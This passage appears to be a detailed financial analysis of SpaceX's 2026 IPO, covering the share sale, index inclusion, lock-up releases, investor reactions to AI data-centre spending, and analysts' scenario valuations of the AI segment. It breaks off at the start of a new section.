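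The spending will also cause losses later if revenue stops growing. The AI segment's capex for the first nine months of 2026 was $40 billion. Spreading all of that over five or six years would add $6.7 billion to $8 billion a year in depreciation, though the real figure will be somewhat lower because buildings last longer than servers. Only part of this depreciation had begun by September. The segment's third-quarter operating profit was just $1.7 billion at an annual rate.

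Johnsen told investors that SpaceX was targeting revenue of $100 billion at an annual rate in December, and Musk said the company would reach it "if we basically did nothing". That requires about $8.3 billion in a month, compared with an average of $4.9 billion in the third quarter. Google's rent provides $0.9 billion of the difference, so about $2.5 billion a month would have to come from elsewhere.

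Musk said SpaceX would have up to 10 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, seven times what it had in June. In the year to June, the AI segment spent $33 billion while adding 1 gigawatt. At that rate, the 8.6 gigawatts needed to reach 10 would cost more than $280 billion. The true cost may be lower, because some of the $33 billion went into sites that were still under construction.

Analysts expect less than that. Gerut's article includes figures Otto cited in October, which show SpaceX's capex rising from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028. It also compares SpaceX's expected debt of $350 billion in 2029 with $50.7 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure seems to be a mix-up, because $50.7 billion was SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of that year, when its debt was only $22.9 billion. If the $350 billion refers to debt, the expected increase is about fifteenfold.

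SpaceX had $100 billion at the end of June, enough to last into 2028 without new funding at the third quarter's rate of cash burn. That estimate excludes large purchases such as the radio spectrum it agreed to buy in October, reportedly for $8 billion. If capex reaches the level analysts forecast, SpaceX would probably have to raise more money from shareholders or lenders sooner, unless its rental income grows almost as fast as its spending.

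## The share sale and the first day of trading

Most of the $100 billion that SpaceX held at the end of June came from one share sale. The company offered 555.6 million new shares at $135 each. It also gave its underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, an option to buy another 83.3 million at the same price, and they used all of it.

| | Main offer | With the extra shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 555.6 million | 638.9 million |
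| Paid by investors | $75.0 billion | $86.25 billion |
| Received by SpaceX after costs | $74.4 billion | $85.7 billion |
| Part of the company sold | 4.2% | 4.9% |

SpaceX described the $85.7 billion as gross proceeds in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), but its prospectus gives that figure as the money left after costs. The oil company Saudi Aramco set the previous IPO record in 2019, when it raised $29.4 billion, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026).

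Banks usually sell the extra shares at the start, before they own them. If the price then falls below the offer price, they buy shares back in the market, which supports the price. If the price stays above the offer price, they exercise the option instead. SpaceX got its last $11 billion because the shares traded well above $135 in their first days.

At the offer price, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion, or $1.59 trillion without the 1.3 billion shares that Musk had not yet earned. Those shares become fully his only if SpaceX's market value passes a series of milestones and the company meets a further condition, which for most of the shares is establishing a permanent colony of a million people on Mars.

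### A price that SpaceX would not move

A company going public usually starts with a price range. Its managers present the business to big investment funds on a tour called a roadshow, and the banks find out how many shares the funds would buy at each price before settling on a final one. SpaceX fixed its price before the roadshow began, which The Next Web's *SpaceX’s $75 billion IPO is well oversubscribed as order books close* called "almost unheard-of".

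In late May, after talks with some investors, SpaceX cut its target valuation from above $2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. The cut suggests that there was a limit to what large investors would pay, although it doesn't show how much of their resistance was about AI.

The fixed price also made the orders less informative. In an ordinary sale, the banks can see demand shrink as the price rises. Here every order was at $135, so the banks couldn't tell from the orders how many investors would have paid $150.

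### Orders for $350 billion of shares

Investors ordered more than $350 billion of shares, about four times what was on sale, as Lipschultz reported in *SpaceX shares close 19% higher after historic US$75 billion IPO*. The asset manager BlackRock asked for at least $5 billion, nearly as much as the year's largest earlier IPO had raised, according to The Next Web's *BlackRock ordered $5 billion in SpaceX shares* (2026). Almost a third of the firms that placed orders received no shares.

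Order totals like this exaggerate demand. A placement agent told ION Analytics that funds expecting to get fewer shares than they wanted were signalling their interest unusually aggressively. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to receive a quarter of its order will order $400 million. If every investor had done the same, the $350 billion would have represented $87.5 billion of real demand, barely more than the value of the shares on sale. Real demand was probably higher, because a fund that orders too much risks getting it all, but we can't tell from the total how much higher.

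SpaceX planned to sell up to 30% of the shares to small investors, who get less than 10% in most deals of this size. They ended up with about 20%, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026).

The orders give little reason to think SpaceX turned to small investors because professionals wouldn't pay its price, though a large allocation to the public can be a sign of that. Small investors asked for more than $100 billion of shares and got about $15 billion, or 15%, while institutions got roughly a quarter of what they asked for. If institutions had been reluctant to buy, the banks would have had more shares left for small investors.

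Small investors mattered more once trading began. On 12 June they bought more SpaceX than any other stock, with net purchases over 3.5 times those of Nvidia, which came second. One investor considering the IPO expected them to buy the "Musk hype" and care little about the company's finances, according to ION Analytics' *SpaceX IPO filing reveals risk of xAI grounding Musk's cash cow*.

### What the 19% rise measured

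The shares opened at $150, reached $176.52 and closed at $160.95, 19% above the offer price. Tully concluded that investors were "all-in" on Musk's promises about AI. Robert Gruendyke, a fund manager at Allspring, was more cautious, and told Lipschultz that SpaceX and its banks had "clearly priced it right, at least for one day".

Most IPOs rise on their first day, including those of companies that have nothing to do with AI. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, made this point in CBS News' *SpaceX stock soars 19% on first day of trading*. He added that SpaceX's IPO was "not a moonshot" and found its opening price disappointing compared with betting markets' predictions.

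Companies and their banks often set the offer price below what they think the market will pay. The discount rewards funds that commit money early and makes an embarrassing first-day fall less likely. SpaceX told its banks that it would keep the price at $135 even after orders had reached several times the number of shares. Banks normally raise the price when orders are that high.

The size of the rise therefore depended on the offer price SpaceX chose as well as on investors' opinions. At the $2 trillion valuation SpaceX had first hoped to exceed, the shares would have cost about $153. If they had then closed at the same $160.95, they would have risen only 5%, even though investors' opinion of xAI would have been the same.

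If SpaceX could have sold all 638.9 million shares at the closing price, it would have raised another $16.6 billion, more than the AI segment's capital expenditure in 2025. It probably couldn't have sold them all at that price, because the price came from trading in only some of them.

A shortage of shares also pushed the price up. Nearly all the earlier owners had agreed not to sell, so investors who had missed out in the IPO could buy only from those who had received shares in it. Unfilled orders came to more than $260 billion. If a tenth of that was genuine and moved into the market, it added $26 billion of demand for a float worth $86 billion at the offer price. Morningstar's *SpaceX jumps 19% in debut, but hurdles lie ahead* warned that sales by the earlier owners would probably end up much larger than the IPO.

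People who thought the price was too high had little influence on it. An investor who owns no shares can bet against a company by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Someone has to lend the shares first, and lock-up agreements normally forbid lending as well as selling. Buyers didn't receive their IPO shares until 15 June, the Monday after trading began. There were therefore probably few shares to borrow on the first day, which left optimistic investors to set the price.

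It isn't clear how much difference this made, because some pessimists would have stayed away anyway. Amanda Lyons of Energy Group Capital thought SpaceX was worth about a third of its IPO valuation, but told Lipschultz that betting against the premium investors pay for Musk had been "a losing trade for a decade".

### How much index funds had to buy

An index fund holds shares in the companies on a published list, in proportions set by the index provider. When a company joins the list, the fund has to buy shares in it at the market price, whatever the fund's managers think of the company's losses. Investors who expect this can buy beforehand and sell to the funds later.

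Nasdaq changed the rules of its Nasdaq-100 index a few weeks before SpaceX listed. Very large newcomers can now normally join after 15 trading days instead of waiting for a scheduled review or a vacancy. Nasdaq (2026) also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be free to trade. It capped the index weight of companies with a small float at three times the value of their tradable shares, after first proposing five times.

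Individual investors objected to the changes in *Letter Type C*, a form letter to the SEC. They warned that funds and retirement savers would have to buy shares in huge, thinly traded companies before trading had established a proper price. Nasdaq replied that the new limit was more conservative than the old method, which counted a company's full listed value once it had passed the 10% minimum.

That is true for a company with a float of, say, 15%. But SpaceX's float was about 5% of the company, or 9% of the class of shares it listed, so the old minimum would have kept it out of the index. The new rules therefore created demand from index funds that would not otherwise have existed.

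The demand can be compared with the float using prices from 26 June, when SpaceX was about to join the Russell indexes, another widely followed group. The banks JPMorgan and Stephens estimated the fund purchases, and Randewich reported their estimates in *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next*.

| | $ billion | Share of the float |
|---|---|---|
| Tradable shares (638.9 million at $153.23) | 97.9 | 100% |
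| Purchases by funds that track Russell indexes | just over 4 | about 4.1% |
| Purchases by funds that track the Nasdaq-100 | 4.3 | 4.4% |
| Both groups of funds | about 8.3 | about 8.5% |

The same purchases came to only 0.4% of the whole company, which was worth about $2 trillion that day. Russell weights companies by their float, so a small float also reduces the amount that its funds must buy, and it did not make the index funds twenty times as powerful. If SpaceX had sold half of the company, those funds would have needed about ten times as many shares, which would still have been about 4% of the float.

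The threefold weight in the Nasdaq-100 made funds buy more than the float alone would justify. Under ordinary float weighting they would have bought about $1.4 billion of shares, so the multiplier added roughly $3 billion of demand, or 3% of the float. That could move the price a little, but it is small compared with the $19 billion of SpaceX shares traded on 26 June alone.

The shares rose just 0.15% on the day Russell funds had to buy billions of dollars' worth. Other investors had known for weeks that the funds would have to buy, and some had probably bought shares to sell to them. On 12 June, the first day of trading, funds tracking these indexes didn't yet have to buy, so they could affect the price only through investors buying ahead of them.

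SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July with an expected weight below 1%, according to Quartz (2026). At that weight, a $10,000 investment in a fund that tracks the index would include less than $100 of SpaceX. The weight can grow as lock-ups end, because Nasdaq updates its count of tradable shares every quarter. Index funds will then have to buy some of the shares that earlier owners sell.

### The index that kept its profit rule

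The S&P 500 is harder to enter. A company must have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. It also needs a year of trading and a float of at least 10%. S&P Global had proposed waiving the profit and float rules for the largest companies and halving the wait to six months. On 4 June, eight days before SpaceX listed, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) announced that it would keep all three rules. Quartz (2026) reported that the index provider didn't want to make exceptions "solely based on" a company's size.

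One index provider therefore refused to relax its rules for a loss-making company, whatever investors thought of the shares. But the refusal can't be treated as a judgment on xAI's losses, because SpaceX would have failed the other two requirements even if it had been profitable.

The profit rule may not keep SpaceX out for long. The company lost $4.8 billion in the first half of 2026, but in October it reported a third-quarter net profit of $4.4 billion, so a fourth-quarter profit of about $0.5 billion would be enough to meet the rule. The one-year wait runs until June 2027.

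### The money is better evidence than the price

Even if these doubts about the first-day price are right, investors paid SpaceX $86 billion before any index fund had to buy shares. SpaceX kept the money when the shares later fell, and it was enough to cover more than five quarters of cash burn at the April-to-June rate.

Buyers could also see the AI segment's losses and capital spending in the prospectus. One prospective investor complained to ION Analytics that "the AI spend is enormous" and that xAI was a drag on the business. Another said that Starlink and the rocket business were good enough to justify overlooking the AI spending for now, but that xAI would soon have to grow revenue quickly.

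The second investor was willing to fund the AI spending because it came with Starlink, and only for a while. The first-day headlines suggested a broader tolerance for that spending.

Some buyers may have cared about neither business. An investor who expects a jump on the first day can buy at $135 and sell at $160 without any view on whether data centres will be profitable. The company still gets the money, but it can't count on that investor to hold the shares for years or to buy more in the next sale.

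### How earlier loss-making companies fared

Shares in unprofitable companies have often done poorly after a successful IPO. They tend to lag those of profitable newcomers by more than 10% in the first 18 months after listing, according to Trivariate Research figures that Lipschultz cited. Truist analysed 30 sizeable technology IPOs and found that more than half had lost money for investors after a year, CBS News reported.

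A stock's first day of trading is a poor guide to its later performance. The design software company Figma rose 250% on its debut in 2025, the largest first-day gain for any US IPO of at least $1 billion. By the time SpaceX listed, Figma was trading about 45% below its offer price.

ION Analytics looked back to Rivian, an electric vehicle maker that listed in 2021, for an example of a company that burned cash on SpaceX's scale relative to its business. It compared the two companies' cash flows using Dealogic data. Rivian's shares rose 29% on their first day, more than SpaceX's did, but fell below their offer price within three months. Rivian had no profitable business like Starlink, and ION Analytics cautioned that the two companies' operations were far from comparable. But both went public long before their spending could pay for itself, so both were likely to need more money from investors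 later.

ION Analytics thought SpaceX might enter a "perennial cycle" of raising money and burning it. The first share sale in such a cycle is the easiest, because buyers have not yet seen how the company uses their money.

Loss-making companies often fall after a strong start, whether or not AI is involved, so the July slump may not be specific to SpaceX. If SpaceX trails profitable newly listed companies by about 10% over its first 18 months, it will have done no worse than the usual loss-maker. A much larger gap would be a reason to look for a cause particular to SpaceX, such as its AI spending, its valuation or Musk.

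### Five percent of the shares, one percent of the votes

Shareholders who dislike SpaceX's spending can vote against its directors, as at most companies, but they don't have enough votes to win. IPO buyers received Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk and other insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten. The IPO buyers own 4.9% of the company but have only 1% of the votes.

Musk has about 82% of the votes. That includes 1.3 billion shares that depend on goals for Mars and off-Earth data centres, which he can already vote. Without them he would have about 78%. Class B holders alone also elect a majority of the board. Nasdaq's rules don't require SpaceX to have a majority of independent directors, and its bylaws require certain shareholder claims to go to arbitration instead of court.

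Outside shareholders who think Musk is spending too much on data centres can complain, but they can act on it only by selling. This makes the share price more important as a sign of displeasure, but also harder to interpret, because it may reflect investors' views of Musk as well as of AI losses. Some may pay less for SpaceX because they object to his control, and others may pay more because they trust him to spend well.

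The share price puts some pressure on Musk. His 1.3 billion unearned shares depend partly on SpaceX's market value, and a low share price makes it more expensive to buy companies with stock. Under the terms in the prospectus, SpaceX would pay for Cursor with $60 billion of its own shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before the deal closed. At $135 a share, SpaceX would have had to issue 444 million shares. At the closing price on 31 July, it would have had to issue about 554 million, nearly as many as it had offered in the IPO.

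## How the shares traded and what moved them

SpaceX's shares closed at $132.01 on 4 December 2026, 2% below the IPO price. In the previous six months they had traded between $104.83 and $225.64. The low was close to the $105 or so implied by the merger terms.

| 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $160.95 | First day of trading |
| 16 June | $201.80 | Highest close |
| 22 June | $154.60 | Down 16.4% in a day |
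| 16 July | $131.11 | First close below the offer price |
| 31 July | $108.37 | About half the June peak |
| 4 August | $125.33 | Second-quarter results, after the close |
| 5 August | $108.27 | Down 13.6% in a day |
| About 9 September | $153.47 | Back above the offer price |
| 20 October | About $147.80 | Third-quarter results, after the close |
| 27 November | $127.44 | Below the offer price again |
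| 4 December | $132.01 | Latest close |

The June prices come from Investing.com's daily price list, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*. Carter (2026) gives the highest close as $211.39 in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*, but that is probably a mistake, because Reuters and the daily list both have $201.80.

### Large moves without any new accounts

SpaceX shares peaked in June, just after options on them began trading, and the peak had little to do with data centres. *SpaceX vaults past Amazon's market value as options listing fuels surge* attributed the wild trading on 16 June to "frenzied action" in the options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A bank that sells one usually buys some of the shares straight away to protect itself, so heavy demand for options can increase demand for the shares. About 322 million SpaceX shares changed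 hands that day, half of the shares that outsiders could trade.

Six days later the shares fell 16.4%, more than they would fall after the August results, although SpaceX published no accounts that day. FXStreet (2026) suggested that investors might be selling before insiders could. SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds in June, within weeks of raising $86 billion. The news that it wanted more money may have lowered the share price that month, but investors already knew about it by August.

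These swings make it risky to attribute any single fall to AI spending. The shares can drop by a sixth in a day without new accounts, so a fall on the day the company publishes results may also be due to chance.

### What investors learned on 4 August

Even so, of everything in the share price history, the August results come closest to testing how investors react to capital spending, because nearly all the other news was good. INDmoney, a brokerage, compared the results with analysts' forecasts.

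| April–June 2026 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.88 billion | $7.81 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $2.10 billion | $3.54 billion |
| Loss per share | $0.23 | $0.09 |
| Capital expenditure | $12.94 billion | $18.37 billion |

Revenue was 14% above the forecast and capex was 42% above it. AI was responsible for the whole overshoot. Patra and Kapadia found that AI capex was 47.5% higher than analysts had expected, while Starlink and the rocket business both spent less than expected. (Melissa Otto told Fortune on the day that AI capex was "more than double what was expected". Patra and Kapadia's lower figure comes from the same Visible Alpha forecasts that Otto's team compiles.)

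The shares fell from $125.33 to $108.27 the next day. Webull attributed the fall to investors' concern that capital spending would not slow down anytime soon. SpaceX had 13.18 billion shares, so the fall took about $225 billion off its market value, more than 40 times the $5.4 billion of unexpected spending.

If investors had thought the extra $5.4 billion was a one-off and completely wasted, the company's market value would have fallen by $5.4 billion. It fell by $225 billion, so they must have changed their minds about later years too. They had some reason to, because Johnsen told them to expect similar capex in each of the next two quarters. That implied about $65 billion for 2026, while analysts had been forecasting $48.7 billion. Semafor described the executives as "blasé" about the increase.

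By a rough calculation, the fall in SpaceX's market value was about as large as if investors had decided that the company would overspend by $5.4 billion every quarter forever and earn nothing from it. That overspending comes to $21.7 billion a year. If investors want a 10% annual return, its present value is $21.7 billion ÷ 0.10, or $217 billion.

Probably few of them believed that. In the days after the results, analysts raised their forecasts of SpaceX's 2026 revenue by 14%, according to Patra and Kapadia, and forecast a $3.1 billion profit for the year instead of a loss. Perhaps investors expected capex to rise by much more than $5.4 billion a quarter and to earn a poor return. Or something other than the results may have caused part of the fall.

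### How much of the fall the market explains

Economists use a method called an event study to separate a company's news from movements in the whole market. They first look at past trading to see how strongly the share usually reacts when the market moves. This sensitivity is called beta. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. They then work out what the market's move on the day of the news would predict, and subtract it:

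abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

Here β is beta and α is the share's usual daily drift, which is close enough to zero to ignore for a single day. If the market falls 2% and Acme, with a beta of 1.5, falls 8%, the market explains 3 points of the fall. The other 5 points are the abnormal return, which the researcher attributes to the news.

Researchers usually estimate beta from at least several months of trading. By 4 August SpaceX had traded for only 36 days, some of them very unusual, so an estimate would be unreliable. Trying several values is safer. On 5 August the S&P 500 fell 0.17% and the Nasdaq-100 fell 0.83%, according to DeFotis in *Closing Bell*.

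| Index | Assumed beta | Fall the index predicts | Fall left to explain | Value of that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 13.4% | $222 billion |
| Nasdaq-100 | 1 | 0.8% | 12.8% | $211 billion |
| Nasdaq-100 | 2 | 1.7% | 12.0% | $197 billion |

The choice makes little difference because the market barely moved. Around $200 billion of the fall was specific to SpaceX, or at least to companies like it.

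The abnormal return in August, a drop of 12.8%, probably wasn't chance. It was about three times the standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of SpaceX's daily moves from 23 June to 2 July, which was 4.4%. If the comparison starts on 15 June instead, it includes the options frenzy and the crash of 22 June. The standard deviation then rises to 8.4%, and the August drop no longer looks exceptional. The later period is probably the fairer guide to August, but neither is long enough to settle the matter.

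The size of the loss also depends on the starting date. The shares rose 9.4% on 4 August, before the results came out, and INDmoney argued that evening that the after-hours fall was mostly a reversal of this rise. By the close on 5 August, the shares were 5.5% below their 3 August price. Over the two days, SpaceX lost about $83 billion in market value, or $15 for each dollar of unexpected spending. The one-day figure is the right one if the rise on 4 August reflected hopes for the results that SpaceX then disappointed, but the two-day figure is better if the rise would have faded anyway.

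### A hundred billion dollars of shares due the next day

The biggest rival explanation for the fall is the lock-up. On 6 August, the day after the fall, insiders would be allowed to sell up to 911.5 million shares, worth about $101 billion. This would bring the number of tradable shares to nearly two and a half times what it had been. Investors who expected insiders to sell had a good reason to sell before them. The broker XTB raised this possibility before trading opened on 5 August.

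SpaceX staggered its lock-up to avoid releasing a huge number of shares at once. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (2026), most insiders and employees could sell 20% of their holdings after the second-quarter results, five slices of about 7% each between August and October, 28% after the third-quarter results, and the rest in December. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, which tracks IPOs, told Fortune (2026) that it was one of the most complicated lock-ups the firm had ever seen.

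This timetable was in the prospectus, so in theory the price should already have allowed for the release of the shares and shouldn't have moved when it happened. On the eve of the release, Roytburg (2026), in *A billion SpaceX shares unlock Thursday. Wall Street isn’t worried*, reported little concern among professionals. But prices have often fallen around such dates, and Axios noted that researchers blamed expiring lock-ups for part of the dot-com crash.

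SpaceX shares rose on 6 August, according to Axios' *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 0.18% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.06% that day, according to CommBank's *Wall Street dips as investors weigh Iran talks and earnings* (2026), so the broader market doesn't explain the rise. Either few insiders sold their newly unlocked shares, or there were enough buyers for the shares they sold.

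Fear of new supply from the lock-up release and the capex surprise would both have pushed the shares down on 5 August, so an event study can't separate their effects. The rise on the day of the release, 6 August, doesn't show that capex alone caused the fall, because the shares would also be expected to rise if investors had sold too much in advance for fear of the release.

### Bets against the shares

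By then, short sellers, who profit when a share falls, had borrowed about 35% of the tradable shares, according to The Next Web. That was roughly 224 million shares, worth $28 billion at the price before the results. The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier* (2026) cited data from the research firm S3 showing that SpaceX had been the most shorted US stock of the previous 30 days.

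This was a big change from the first day of trading, when pessimists could find few shares to borrow. The July price probably reflected their views much better than the June price did. Some may have thought the data centres were a waste of money, while others may have expected only a temporary drop when the lock-up ended, and the size of their bets doesn't show how many held each view.

Short selling also makes a share's price swing more in both directions. Short sellers push the price down when they sell borrowed shares, and push it up when they eventually have to buy the same number back. If many of them had bet on a crash on 6 August and none came, their purchases would have helped lift the price that day and in the following weeks.

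### Other companies that spent heavily on AI

When big technology companies reported results that summer, investors punished Alphabet and Tesla for their spending but rewarded Microsoft and Amazon, whose revenue growth was speeding up and whose customers had committed to a great deal of future business (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots*).

The split among the four suggests that investors were checking whether customers would pay for the AI spending. If investors had turned against the spending itself, all four should have fallen.

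Trading in chipmakers on 5 August also suggests that investors had not lost faith in AI generally. Nvidia rose 3.84% while SpaceX and Nvidia's competitor AMD fell, according to cappnotes (2026), in *Closing Look*. SpaceX's capex pays for Nvidia chips, so a general loss of faith in AI would have hurt both companies' shares. But Nvidia may also have risen because Musk had just said that SpaceX would use only Nvidia chips, and a newspaper reported that it would stop buying AMD's.

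### From $108 to $153 in five weeks

The shares recovered from their August fall. Tokenomist's *Lockup & Vesting Tracker* shows a price of $153.47 around 9 September. That was 42% above the 5 August close and well above the price before the results. By then outsiders could trade about 1.87 billion shares, three times as many as in June.

Investors paid more for SpaceX even though more of its shares were available and they knew about the higher spending. This fits better with a temporary fear of the lock-up, or with them reconsidering results that had led analysts to raise their profit forecasts, than with investors having decided the spending was useless.

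Index funds may have helped support the share price in August. The Nasdaq-100 limits a company's weight according to its tradable shares, so the August release of insiders' shares allowed SpaceX's weight to grow. TD Securities told CNN (2026) that it could rise from about 1% to more than 3.5% in September. Funds had needed about $4.3 billion of shares when SpaceX joined the index, so this increase would have required very roughly another $11 billion. Traders who expected this could buy in August and sell to the funds later. Insiders were free to sell about nine times as much stock as the funds would need, but unlike the funds, they didn't have to trade.

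### October: more spending and a higher price

On 20 October SpaceX said it would spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capex in the fourth quarter, about twice the third-quarter amount. In August, Johnsen had led investors to expect about $18 billion. The shares still rose 6.6% in after-hours trading, to $157.59, according to Investing.com's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*.

| | August results | October results |
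|---|---|---|
| Revenue compared with forecast | 14% higher | 13% higher |
| Earnings per share compared with forecast | $0.14 better | $0.22 better |
| Capex in the quarter | $18.4 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Capex for each dollar of revenue | $2.35 | $1.34 |
| Planned capex for the next quarter | About the same | $35–40 billion |
| First after-hours reaction | −7.5% | +6.6% |

Revenue beat forecasts by almost the same percentage in August and October, but planned capex rose far more in October. If investors simply sold when capex rose, the shares would have fallen more in October than in August.

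One difference was that the spending seemed to bring in more revenue. In August, the AI segment's quarterly capex had risen by $4.65 for every extra dollar of its quarterly revenue. In October, it had risen by about 12 cents per extra dollar, though some of the new revenue came from the purchase of Cursor. In the same announcement as the huge spending, SpaceX forecast total revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, more than double the third quarter's.

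Profit may also have contributed to the rise, because this was SpaceX's first profitable quarter since the IPO. Musk also revealed on the call that SpaceX and Tesla had each set up a special committee and begun merger talks, according to *美股异动* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Some of the rise could have been a reaction to that news, which was unrelated to spending. October therefore has the same weakness as August, because several pieces of news reached investors at once.

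The gain after the October results disappeared within days, just as investors had reversed their August reaction within weeks. Carter reported that insiders became free to sell another 1.3 billion shares on 22 October and that the stock lost about 9% that day. By 28 October it was at $145.23, slightly below its price before the results. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) recorded a further fall to $127.44 on 27 November.

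### Do investors object to the spending itself?

Investors' first reaction was to mark SpaceX down for higher AI spending in August, but not in October. The simplest explanation for both reactions is that investors object to spending when they can't see the revenue that will pay for it. This also fits their different treatment of Microsoft and Alphabet. Lango, an analyst quoted in InvestmentNews' *SpaceX stock tumbles as earnings reveal 'enormous price of growth'*, said in August that investors wanted clearer evidence of returns to match the spending.

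A reasonable objection to this account is that the August results showed AI revenue more than tripling from the previous quarter and beating forecasts. If that didn't count as matching revenue, the account could be used to explain any outcome after the fact. It holds up only if "matching" means revenue is growing about as fast, in dollars, as spending. The August results fell well short of that standard, and the October results did not.

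If this account is right, the shares should fall by more than the market does when SpaceX announces more capex without raising its revenue forecast. If they fall even when revenue keeps up, investors have probably started to object to the spending itself. SpaceX's next results are due on 25 February 2027 and will include the $35 billion to $40 billion quarter.

The kind of revenue could matter too. Cory Johnson of Epistrophy Capital Research said in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* that SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed. He thought renting it out was a worse long-term business than having a great AI model. An investor who agrees might welcome the rental income but still not pay much for it, because the customers can leave with 90 days' notice.

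### The December lock-up

The 180-day lock-up ends after trading closes on 8 December. Up to 797.6 million more shares, worth about $105 billion at the 4 December price, will then be free to trade.

The summer slump delayed part of this release. Insiders could have sold an extra 10% of their holdings in August if the shares had closed at least 30% above the offer price, or $175.50, on five of the ten trading days up to 6 August. The shares closed below $135 on all ten days, so the release of that 10% moved to December. The delay kept extra shares off the market when supply was already the main fear.

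The December release is large in dollars but small next to what investors can already trade.

| Release | Shares freed | Increase in tradable shares | Share price that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Up to 911.5 million | 143% | Rose |
| 22 October | About 1.3 billion | Nearly half (estimate) | Fell about 9% |
| 8 December | Up to 797.6 million | Less than a fifth (estimate) | Not yet known |

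The first two releases show no consistent effect. The price rose with the larger increase in tradable shares and fell with the smaller one. However, the October shares arrived just after a jump in the price, when insiders had more reason to sell. The December shares amount to more than eight days of normal trading. If their owners sell gradually, buyers should be able to absorb them without much trouble. If many sell in the first week, the price could fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

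Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on 3 December that a committee was still assessing the merger and that there might be no deal. SpaceX shares fell 4.9% the next day, and 金融界 linked the fall to her remarks. But Investing.com showed Nvidia down 7.8% and Oracle down 9.4% at the same time, so a general fall in AI stocks could explain all of SpaceX's drop.

At $132.01, the shares need to gain 2.3% to reach the $135 offer price. They were below it on 27 November, above it on 3 December and below it again on 4 December. If the price stays near this level after 8 December, whether SpaceX passes the test of holding $135 will depend on the day and on how technology shares as a whole have moved since June.

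The number of freely tradable shares has changed much more than the price. In June, trading in about 5% of SpaceX's shares set the company's market value. By early December, outsiders and insiders could freely trade about 37% of the shares, roughly 5 billion, and the price was still close to the IPO price. The other large block, about 7.8 billion shares including all of Musk's, stays locked up into 2027.

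## What analysts thought the AI business was worth

IPO buyers paid for Starlink, the rockets and the AI segment together, so the $135 price doesn't show how much they valued the AI segment. Analysts estimate that with a sum-of-the-parts valuation, in which they value each division separately and add up the results.

The method also works backwards. Suppose Acme, the computing company from the earlier examples, also owns a broadband company, and the stock market values the whole at $7.5 billion. If the broadband company is worth $5 billion and Acme has no cash or debt, investors must be paying $2.5 billion for the computing business. If broadband is worth $6 billion, they are paying only $1.5 billion. Raising the broadband estimate by 20% lowers the computing estimate by 40%, so the computing estimate depends heavily on the accuracy of the broadband one.

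Analysts mostly value the divisions themselves using discounted cash flow. They forecast how much cash a business will bring in or use up each year, and count later years for less because investors could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. At the 9.3% annual rate Morningstar used for SpaceX, a dollar due in ten years is worth 41 cents today. A business that burns cash for a decade can therefore be valuable only if it earns a great deal afterwards.

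### Three futures for data centres in space

Morningstar's *When Unicorns Fly* (2026), published ten days before the listing, valued SpaceX's businesses at $780 billion. Starlink and the rockets made up $611 billion of that and AI $170 billion. Within a week, *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate to about $830 billion including the money from the IPO, or $63 a share, which was less than half the offer price.

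Hardly any of the AI value came from Grok or X. Morningstar didn't rank Grok among the leading models, and none of the outcomes it tried for Grok changed the AI valuation much. The valuation depended mainly on whether SpaceX could run data centres on solar-powered satellites launched cheaply on Starship. Nobody had done this commercially, and Owens and colleagues didn't expect to know before 2028 whether it would work, so they averaged three possible outcomes.

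| Scenario | Data centres in orbit | Probability | Value of AI, $ billion | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Supply a fifth of AI computing by 2040 | 7% | 1,370 | 96 |
| Middle case | Supply about 4% | 50% | 284 | 142 |
| No Go | Fail, and SpaceX gives up around 2028 | 43% | −82 | −35 |
| **Weighted average** | | | | **203** |

The computing forecasts behind the table exclude Russia and China. In the middle case, the AI segment burns cash for another ten years but is still worth $284 billion, because it earns large profits after that.

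These assumptions are more favorable to SpaceX than the low valuation suggests. SpaceX succeeds in selling computing power from orbit in two of the three scenarios, which have a combined probability of 57%. Even so, Owens and colleagues could reach $135 only by giving the Moonshot a 77% chance, the middle case 23% and failure 0%.

The 7% chance Morningstar gives the Moonshot scenario is a judgement, and readers can substitute their own. Moving ten percentage points of probability from No Go to Moonshot adds about $145 billion to the valuation, or $11 a share. Even a 27% chance of Moonshot, almost four times Morningstar's figure, would give a valuation of only about $85 a share.

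In *SpaceX Update*, Granda (2026) checked 51 of SpaceX's past commitments and found that the company had delivered 66% of them but only 17% on time, with an average delay of 2.2 years. If all of a project's cash flows arrive 2.2 years late, its present value falls by about 18% at Morningstar's discount rate.

### Damodaran's sum

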